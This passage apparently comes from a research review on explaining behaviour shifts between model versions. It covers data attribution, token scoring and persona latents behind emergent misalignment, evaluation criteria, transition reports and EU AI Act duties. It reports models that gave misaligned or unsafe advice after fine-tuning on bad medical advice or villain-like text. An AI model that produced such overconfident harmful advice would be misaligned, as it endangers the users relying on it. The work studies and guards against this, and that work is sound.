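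The researchers also tried the methods on real conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection of which 2 to 3 per cent is toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, gave the best result here, though all these evil scores are close to zero on a scale that runs to 100.

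### Scoring single tokens

A harmful answer may be harmful because of a few words. *TAME* scores each token in the training answers by how much more likely the update made it. The experiment starts from a published Llama-3.1-8B model with a LoRA fine-tune on bad medical advice. If θ₀ are the original weights and Δθ is the whole update, the score of a token y is

s = log p(y | θ₀ + Δθ) − log p(y | θ₀),

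where both probabilities are conditional on the question and the answer so far. This takes no gradients, only one run of each version over the data. The score is an exact difference between the versions, but it does not show which examples caused it. A token can score highly because the model learned it from hundreds of other answers.

Of the 409,330 tokens, the 5 per cent with the highest scores accounted for 32 per cent of the total increase. The highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms but many words that reassure or minimise, such as "completely", "safe" and "just". The paper concludes that emergent misalignment may come less from the medical content than from its unwarranted confidence.

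To test whether the high-scoring tokens matter, the researchers fine-tuned small new models on the same answers but excluded the highest-scoring 40 per cent of tokens from the loss. The excluded tokens stayed in the text as context, but the models weren't trained to produce them. A control excluded an equal number of tokens at random. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times.

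| Tokens excluded from the loss | Llama 1B: misaligned answers | Qwen 1.5B: misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% (69 of 800) | 4.5% (36 of 800) |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% (3 of 800) | 0.1% (1 of 800) |

Excluding the high-scoring tokens cut misalignment 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, while random exclusion did not reduce it significantly in either model. The exact factors mean little because they rest on three answers and one, respectively, and each condition had only one trained model.

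The random control is also less strict than it looks. The top 10 per cent of tokens hold half the total increase, so the top 40 per cent must hold at least two thirds of it, and probably far more. Excluding them removes most of what the model learned from the update, whatever that was. The original model also tends to predict high-scoring tokens poorly, so excluding them removes much more of the loss than excluding random tokens does. A fairer control would exclude low-scoring tokens that the original model predicted equally poorly. The paper leaves this to future work.

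The models may therefore have stayed aligned because they hardly learned the bad advice. The paper argues against this by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on answers held back from training. Compared with the random control, perplexity in Llama rose 3.7-fold on the words of assurance and minimisation and only 1.3-fold on medical terms. But in an answer telling someone that a scan "isn't necessary", the bad advice is in "isn't necessary", not in "scan". A model that predicts medical terms well but phrases like "isn't necessary" badly may have failed to learn the advice. The paper reports no test in which the models answered medical questions.

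Evidence for the confidence explanation is mixed. Rare words can score highly just because their probability has more room to rise. In a comparison of words of similar rarity, words of assurance and minimisation were still over-represented among the highest scores in Llama, but hardly at all in Qwen. Paulo and colleagues found a moderate correlation with overconfidence using different data and a different method, which gives the explanation some independent support.

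### Tracing a concept to text from before the update

If an update strengthens a concept that the model already had, the fine-tuning data can't show where the concept came from. Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of the persona latents that cause and correct misalignment in four open models. The models' pretraining data are not public, so they used one million web pages from an open corpus instead, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 latents, they ranked the pages by the latent's average activation on each page, which is essentially what Vector Filter does with fine-tuning data.

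The top pages included fan-site descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic political writing. To check that the pages were relevant, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its latents. In 21 of 23 cases, that latent became more active.

However, the models did not become coherently misaligned. The researchers took pages for three latents, one in each of three models, and rewrote them as answers to suitable questions while keeping their content and tone. The most misaligned of the resulting models gave misaligned answers 4.6 per cent of the time, and almost a third of its answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, misalignment reached 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than a tenth of its answers incoherent. The same procedure and training settings gave 4.0 per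 cent with random pages. Misalignment therefore depends on both the content of the pages and the form in which that content is presented to the model.

These results show what kind of text can activate or strengthen a latent. They don't show that such text created it, and Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. A page may activate the latent for villains because the model had already learned the concept elsewhere. Testing this directly would require pretraining a model without such pages, which the team could not afford.

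### Access, noise and transfer

Outside auditors rarely have the fine-tuning data, and TracIn also needs intermediate checkpoints. Even a provider with both has to allow for noise. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of one model with different seeds, the rank correlation between the runs' influence scores was 0.75 to 0.85. That is enough to separate the top fifth of examples from the bottom fifth, but the single most influential example could easily change from one run to the next.

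A provider could use much less computing by scoring the data on a small model and applying the results to a large one, if their scores agreed. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from OLMo and from models in the Qwen and Llama families. For the advice about cars, most of the correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores mostly moved the misalignment rate in the right direction, but by less than OLMo's own scores did. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. Errors in the scores may explain part of the disagreement, since nobody knows the true influence of any example.

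Token scores may transfer better. In *TAME*, scores from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still worked on students with 1 to 1.5 billion, but each student belonged to the same family as the model that produced its scores.

### Reinforcement learning and several rounds of training

Supervised fine-tuning has a fixed list of examples, which makes it clear what removing one would mean. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, and a typical update changes the weights by

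η × (score − average score) × ∇ log p(answer).

An investigator who has kept all the answers and scores can still divide the change among the steps, as TracIn does. The sum would show which answers moved the model towards the new behaviour, but no longer what would happen without them. If the developer removed a prompt from the tenth step, the model would be slightly different at the eleventh and would write different answers from then on, so most of the later training examples would change too. The cause may also be the scoring system, which could have rewarded the same mistake in any answer that contained it.

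Attribution is harder when a model is trained in several rounds, even when all the data are fixed. Suppose a developer trains a model with no misalignment on stories about villains, which raises its misalignment rate to 2 per cent, and then on bad medical advice, which raises it to 30 per cent. Dividing the change along the training path attributes 2 percentage points to the stories and 28 to the medical advice. But if the medical advice alone would also have produced a rate of only 2 per cent, then leaving out either round would have prevented nearly all of the misalignment, and the medical advice gets the larger share only because it came last.

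Influence functions have a related problem. They assume that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, but the second round of training moves it away from any minimum the first round reached. Retraining without a round, or with a placebo in its place, is a more reliable way to find out what that round contributed.

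## Choosing and combining the families

An investigator who has confirmed a shift rarely can, or needs to, run every method on every layer and training example. Which methods to use depends on the question, what the provider will share, and how strong the answer has to be. Ciaperoni and colleagues offer ten criteria as guiding principles for judging a comparative explanation, and don't expect every method to meet all ten.

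### Ten criteria for a comparative explanation

| | Criterion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Aligned measurement | Did both versions get the same prompts, targets, probes and decoding settings? |
| D2 | Localisation | Where in the model is the change that affects the behaviour? |
| D3 | Relevance to the shift | Does the difference appear when the behaviour changes, and disappear when it doesn't? |
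| D4 | Robustness | Does the explanation stay the same with reworded prompts and other training seeds? |
| D5 | Specificity to the update | Would a different update have produced the same difference? |
| D6 | Causal verifiability | Does altering the suspected factor alter the behaviour? |
| D7 | Operability | Can developers use the explanation to reverse the shift without damaging anything else? |
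| D8 | Onset | At which checkpoint did the internal change first appear? |
| D9 | Traceability | Can someone else follow each claim back to the data, settings and checkpoints behind it? |
| D10 | Clarity | Can the intended readers understand the explanation and see which parts of it are causal? |

The revised paper matches eight criteria to their nearest equivalents in work on single models. Localisation, for example, means finding the components behind an output in that work, and finding the components behind a change in outputs in comparisons between versions. Specificity and onset have no equivalent, because a model examined alone has no update and no history.

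Onset here means the step at which the internal factor that is supposed to explain the jump in the score first appears. If that factor appears only after the behaviour has changed, it can't have caused the change. A change-point test on the scores can find the step at which the score jumped, but this is easy to confuse with the onset of the factor.

Relevance and specificity are also separate criteria. Suppose fine-tuning on any text makes a model less responsive to alarming words, and so it recommends urgent care less often. The lost responsiveness is relevant to the shift but not specific to the update. Now suppose bad medical advice also teaches the model to write shorter answers, which has no effect on what it recommends. This change is specific to the update but irrelevant to the shift. A placebo helps with both criteria. If the placebo's behaviour did not shift, any internal difference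 it shares with the updated model deserves less weight.

### How far the match with the families holds

In February the group also matched the criteria to the families that most naturally support them:

| Family | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 | D8 | D9 | D10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | ● | | ● | | | | | | | ● |
| Probing | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | |
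| Representation similarity | ● | ● | | ● | | | | ● | | |
| Concept discovery | | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | | | ● |
| Mechanistic interventions | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | | |
| Data attribution | | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |

Taken literally, this means that four families are enough to meet all ten criteria and that probes are never needed. Only mechanistic interventions offer causal verifiability, only representation similarity offers onset, and only data attribution offers specificity and traceability. Together, these three families meet every criterion except clarity, which either feature attribution or concept discovery can add.

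The group doesn't follow this matching in its own work. Its proposed procedure for finding onset uses probes. It tested specificity with a placebo model, which belongs to none of the six families, and it treats traceability and clarity as properties of the written report. The matching is the group's judgement of what each family suits, and no experiment supports it.

The least convincing entry is the one that credits only data attribution with specificity. An influence method can rank the training examples of any update, even a placebo, and some example will always rank first. To learn whether the top examples caused the shift, an investigator has to build another control model by removing them and retraining. Traceability isn't unique to data attribution either, since a team can document a probe as thoroughly as a list of training examples. Most of the methods can also help date a change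 if the developer saved intermediate checkpoints.

The case for causal verifiability is stronger for mechanistic interventions, at least when the claim is about a model's internals. But researchers can also test causal claims outside the model by changing one thing and measuring the behaviour again. Deleting "mild" from a prompt tests a claim about wording, and retraining without certain examples tests a claim about data. Ciaperoni and colleagues accept that text-only experiments like theirs on Llama can support claims about input-level factors.

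Most of the criteria concern a study's design more than its family of methods. A probing study with matched settings, several seeds, a placebo and saved checkpoints meets more of them than a patching experiment on a single pair of models. It makes sense to choose the family based on the question and then apply the criteria to the result.

### Choosing by question, access and cost

| Question | Where to start | Access | Main cost | Test of the answer |
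|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the behaviour change? | Paired test on both versions' answers | Text only | One answer per prompt from each version | New prompts |
| Did the content of the update cause it? | Placebo model | Ability to fine-tune the reference model | One training run per suspected ingredient | Direct comparison of updated model and placebo |
| What else changed? | A language model that compares the answers | Text only | About 1,000 pairs of answers | Frequency and accuracy on new prompts |
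| Which words gained or lost weight? | Feature attribution | Token probabilities for occlusion, internals for gradients | One run per token, or several gradients per prompt | Edit the words in every version |
| Can the model still tell that a prompt has some property? | Probing | Internals, plus labelled prompts | One small classifier per layer and version | Remove the information and measure behaviour |
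| At which layers do the versions diverge? | Representation similarity | Internals | One run per prompt and version | Patch those layers |
| Which concepts changed? | Concept discovery | Internals | From one subtraction to training a large dictionary | Return the concept to its old strength |
| Which internal difference produces the behaviour? | Mechanistic interventions | Internals of both versions | A full set of new answers for each component | Reverse patch, other late layers, placebo |
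| Which training examples produced it? | Data attribution | Internals and training records | A gradient for every example | Remove the examples and retrain |
| When did the internal change begin? | Probes or similarity scores | Internals and saved checkpoints | The method's usual cost times the number of checkpoints | Patch between earlier and later checkpoints |

Screening usually comes before patching because it takes much less computation. Comparing hidden states on the 150 medical prompts takes 300 runs, and neither version has to generate any text. Patching each of the small model's 24 layers on the 93 urgent scenarios takes 2,232 complete answers, or 4,464 in both directions, with both versions running for every token. That is a lot of computation for a large model but manageable for one with half a billion weights. Patching every layer is worth considering for a model that small, because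 the result then doesn't depend on whether a similarity score identified the right layers.

Outside auditors often have only the models' text. They can still confirm a shift, search the answers for other shifts and test the effect of particular wordings, but they usually need the provider's help to get a placebo. Auditors who have the weights of both versions can use every family except data attribution. They could also train a placebo on their own data, but without the provider's records they may not be able to match the original fine-tuning settings.

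The choice of method depends on the team's purpose as much as on its access. A team deciding whether to release an update needs the first three rows of the table and may need nothing more. A team that has already decided to retrain should look at the training data next, since it can't work out which examples to drop from knowing that layer 22 differs. Internal methods are worth the effort when retraining is too expensive or when someone suspects a change that doesn't show in the model's answers.

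### An order of work

Ciaperoni and colleagues outline a two-stage procedure. The first stage uses probes at every layer of every checkpoint to find a window in which the internal change seems to begin. The second tests candidate components by patching in both directions between checkpoints from before and after the onset. A candidate counts only if its effect recurs across seeds and reworded prompts and patching it doesn't affect other behaviours. The procedure maps how much each component matters at each checkpoint. The researchers haven't run it on the medical model, for which they examined no intermediate checkpoints.

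Many developers won't have saved the checkpoints either. The steps below require only two versions and a placebo, and those that use the fewest resources come first.

1. Before examining any internals, write down the metric, the threshold, the similarity measure and the layers that qualify as candidates. Set some prompts aside for the final test.
2. Confirm the shift on paired answers and compare the updated model with the placebo. If both shifted equally, the suspected content is probably not to blame, and a search for the mechanism of its harm would be wasted.
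3. Have a language model compare the two versions' answers, in case the update changed something else that matters more.
4. Compute similarity profiles for the updated model and the placebo, each against the reference model. Train probes for properties that the behaviour depends on, and rank the concepts that changed. Keep the few differences that are clearly larger in the updated model than in the placebo.
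5. Turn each candidate into a prediction that could fail. For example: copying the reference model's states at this layer will recover at least half of the fall, and copying the placebo's states will do about as well.
6. Test the predictions on the prompts set aside, in both directions, and count incoherent answers.
7. If the training records are available, rank the examples, remove the highest, retrain with several seeds and measure the behaviour again.

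A developer who only wants better data can skip from step 3 to step 7. Without a placebo, step 4 still produces candidates, but many of them will be ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

### Choosing the layer before seeing the patch

Step 1 matters because a search over layers will usually find something. Suppose that no layer matters and an investigator tests all 24 at the 5 per cent level. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

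1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. When some layer does matter, the best of 24 results will tend to have benefited from luck, so its recovered fraction will look too high.

Replacing a layer because its patch produced nonsense is a milder version of the same problem. The group did this with Qwen3-4B and disclosed it. The replacement is easier to defend if researchers set a rule beforehand, such as rejecting any layer where more than 5 per cent of the patched answers are incoherent and moving to the next on the list.

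Fresh prompts solve the problem of selection, but splitting a small test set is a poor way to get them. The patch at layer 22 raised the medical model's urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, with a p-value of 0.013 on all 93 scenarios. With half as many scenarios, the same rise would have a p-value of roughly 0.06. Writing another hundred urgent scenarios would take much less effort than the rest of the investigation.

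### When the families disagree

Some disagreements between methods disappear once it is clear what each one measured, but others need a further test. For example, probes may detect urgency as well as before, while patching a late layer restores the advice. Both results can be right, because the update may have left the information in place but changed how the model uses it.

| One result | The conflicting result | What to conclude |
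|---|---|---|
| Similarity is low at a layer | Patching that layer recovers nothing | The difference may not matter, or a second component also needs restoring. Try the reverse patch |
| Similarity is high at every layer | A patch restores the behaviour | The change probably lies in directions that carry little variance. Trust the patch |
| A word gained attribution | Deleting it has the same effect in both versions | Drop the claim about the word |
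| A concept grew stronger | The behaviour moved the opposite way | Suspect the label first, then a change in the direction that stores the concept |
| Some examples rank highest | Removing them changes nothing | Others may teach the same thing. Remove a larger group before rejecting the ranking |
| The updated model differs internally | The placebo differs as much, without a shift in behaviour | The difference alone is not enough to produce the shift |

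A successful intervention is generally stronger evidence than a correlation, because the investigator changed something and the behaviour changed as a result. A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because backup components can hide a real effect and a transplanted state can break the model for unrelated reasons. When two correlational results conflict, the one checked against a placebo deserves more trust.

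Agreement between methods can also mislead if they depend on the same earlier choice. In the medical study, the group used CKA to choose layer 22, then trained its dictionary of concepts and its classifier on that layer and did its steering and patching there. All four results are compatible with layer 22 being important, but none could have identified a different layer. The only other layer the group patched in that model was layer 3, where the two versions barely differ. The word scores and the influence scores didn't depend on the choice of layer, but they don't show where in the model the change is. Repeating the concept analysis at layers 12 and 18 would be a better check than adding a fifth method at layer 22.

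### The transition report

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that a provider set out the results in a transition report, and they complete one for the medical model.

| Part | What it records | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System identification | Both versions, the type of update, the test prompts and the placebo | |
| 2. Behavioural shift | The metric, both scores and the size of the change | D1 |
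| 3. Localisation | Where the versions diverge, with checks on stability | D2, D4 |
| 4. Contrastive signal | Words, concepts and training examples associated with the shift | D3 |
| 5. Causal evidence and controls | Placebo results and patches | D5, D6 |
| 6. Actionable lever | A way to reverse the shift and a recommended remedy | D7 |
| 7. Traceability | Checkpoints, prompts, code and settings | D9 |
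| 8. Clarity and calibration | Which claims are correlational, which are causal, and known limitations | D10 |
| 9. Open items | What nobody has examined yet | D8 |
| 10. Regulatory mapping | Evidence that bears on particular laws | |

The group intends the report for several readers. A committee could use it to hold back a release until the problem is fixed. If users later complain, whoever handles the incident could start from it, and an outside auditor could review it along with the data and code. The February version also recommends that companies make such comparisons a condition of release for important updates in high-stakes uses.

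Part 8 is probably the most useful, because the writer has to classify every finding as correlational or causal. The medical report lists the similarity profile and the word scores as correlational, and patching and steering as causal. Calling steering causal is generous, since its effect appears only in sample outputs. The report also acknowledges that the concept labels are approximate and that the safety scores depend on the model acting as judge.

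Part 9 has one entry, the onset of the shift, which the group has not studied and recommends examining before the next release. Such a gap is easy to leave out of an ordinary paper, and the format helps by reserving a place for it.

But part 9 omits several other gaps in the medical study that belong there. The report gives no placebo results for the similarity profile, the word scores or the concepts. Part 2 describes the shift as confirmed without giving the 10-point threshold. Part 6 describes the steering direction as a lever, but the report includes no measurement of damage to other behaviours, which the group's own definition of operability requires to be small. A template could prevent most of these omissions by requiring a placebo figure, or the words "not measured", beside every finding in parts 3 to 6.

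### What the report offers under current law

The medical report names three provisions of the EU's AI Act. These now apply from widely different dates because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review (2026), and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The amended *Article 113* sets the general dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the later date for regulated products.

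| Provision | Subject | What the report offers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | Definition of a substantial modification | The size of the change in a safety-relevant behaviour | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 12 | Logs of high-risk systems | A record of the update, the shift and the tests | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
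| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | A candidate chain of causes | 2 August 2026, apparently |

If an update is a substantial modification, the provider may need a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold, so a fall of 18.3 points doesn't determine whether the update qualifies. The medical report's evidence here is also purely behavioural, and a provider could supply it after a paired test without using any of the six families.

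Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. The report describes one update and is written afterward, so it could accompany those logs but not replace them.

Explanation can contribute most under Article 73. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) applies the article's reporting duty to serious incidents and widespread infringements involving high-risk systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities and timely corrective measures among the duty's purposes, and a provider who knows the cause can correct a system faster. In the medical report's candidate chain, the link through weakened symptom concepts is only correlational, so a provider who gave an authority the whole chain as the established cause would overstate the evidence.

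Article 73 appears to have begun to apply on 2 August 2026, the date *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for provisions that were not already in force and that the Omnibus did not postpone. But the article covers high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it may have little practical effect before then.

A transitional rule could make evidence about updates more important. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the date of application comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The Act treats systems for public authorities separately. A transition report could help show how much an update changed a system. But the rule refers to design, and a regulator might not count fine-tuning as a design change even if it greatly altered the model's advice.

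Outside the EU, the medical report covers China's rules on generative AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Ciaperoni and colleagues offer their documented findings as evidence for an internal safety assessment under the Chinese rules. They offer the summary of the behavioural change, the findings about risk and the material needed to reproduce them for transparency reporting under SB 53. SB 53 targets developers of frontier models, so a report on a model with half a billion weights can only illustrate the format.

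None of this establishes compliance, as the group states in the report. Compliance depends on the system, the jurisdiction and an authoritative legal assessment. The group presents the format as a candidate reporting standard, not a certificate.

### Whether the framework adds more than formality

One view is that existing comparative methods are enough, and that the new framework of ten criteria only gives them a notation. Researchers were comparing models before and after an update long before the framework was proposed. In 2021 they measured layer-by-layer similarity after fine-tuning, and in 2024 they patched between versions and built crosscoders. Placebos are ordinary experimental practice, and the group that proposed the criteria says eight of them adapt existing standards for single models. There is also no obvious shortage of checklists, since Barez and colleagues propose a five-dimension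 framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that existing comparisons are ad hoc and tied to particular methods, with little agreement about which claims each kind of evidence can support. Some published work supports this view. *Delta-Crosscoder* compared identical copies of a model but reported no placebo. Two studies of circuits reached opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning reuses a model's old mechanism or rewires it. A common baseline for how much circuits vary by chance would have made their results easier to reconcile. The specificity and robustness criteria require these missing comparisons.

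The medical study also shows that having the list isn't enough. The same researchers wrote the criteria and still left out several of the comparisons the criteria recommend. The three-part definition of a comparative explainer seems to have made even less practical difference, since their own word scores don't follow it.

Researchers could test whether the criteria lead to better conclusions. The February version calls for shared collections of model pairs with known changes, on which researchers would score explanations for how consistently they locate a change, how robust they are and how well they predict the effects of targeted interventions. Giving the ten criteria to half of the participating teams would show whether those teams identify the planted cause more often. For now, the best evidence for the framework is the Llama experiment, where a placebo trained on creative writing showed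 that a conclusion about medical training was unsupported. An investigator could use that control without adopting the rest of the framework.
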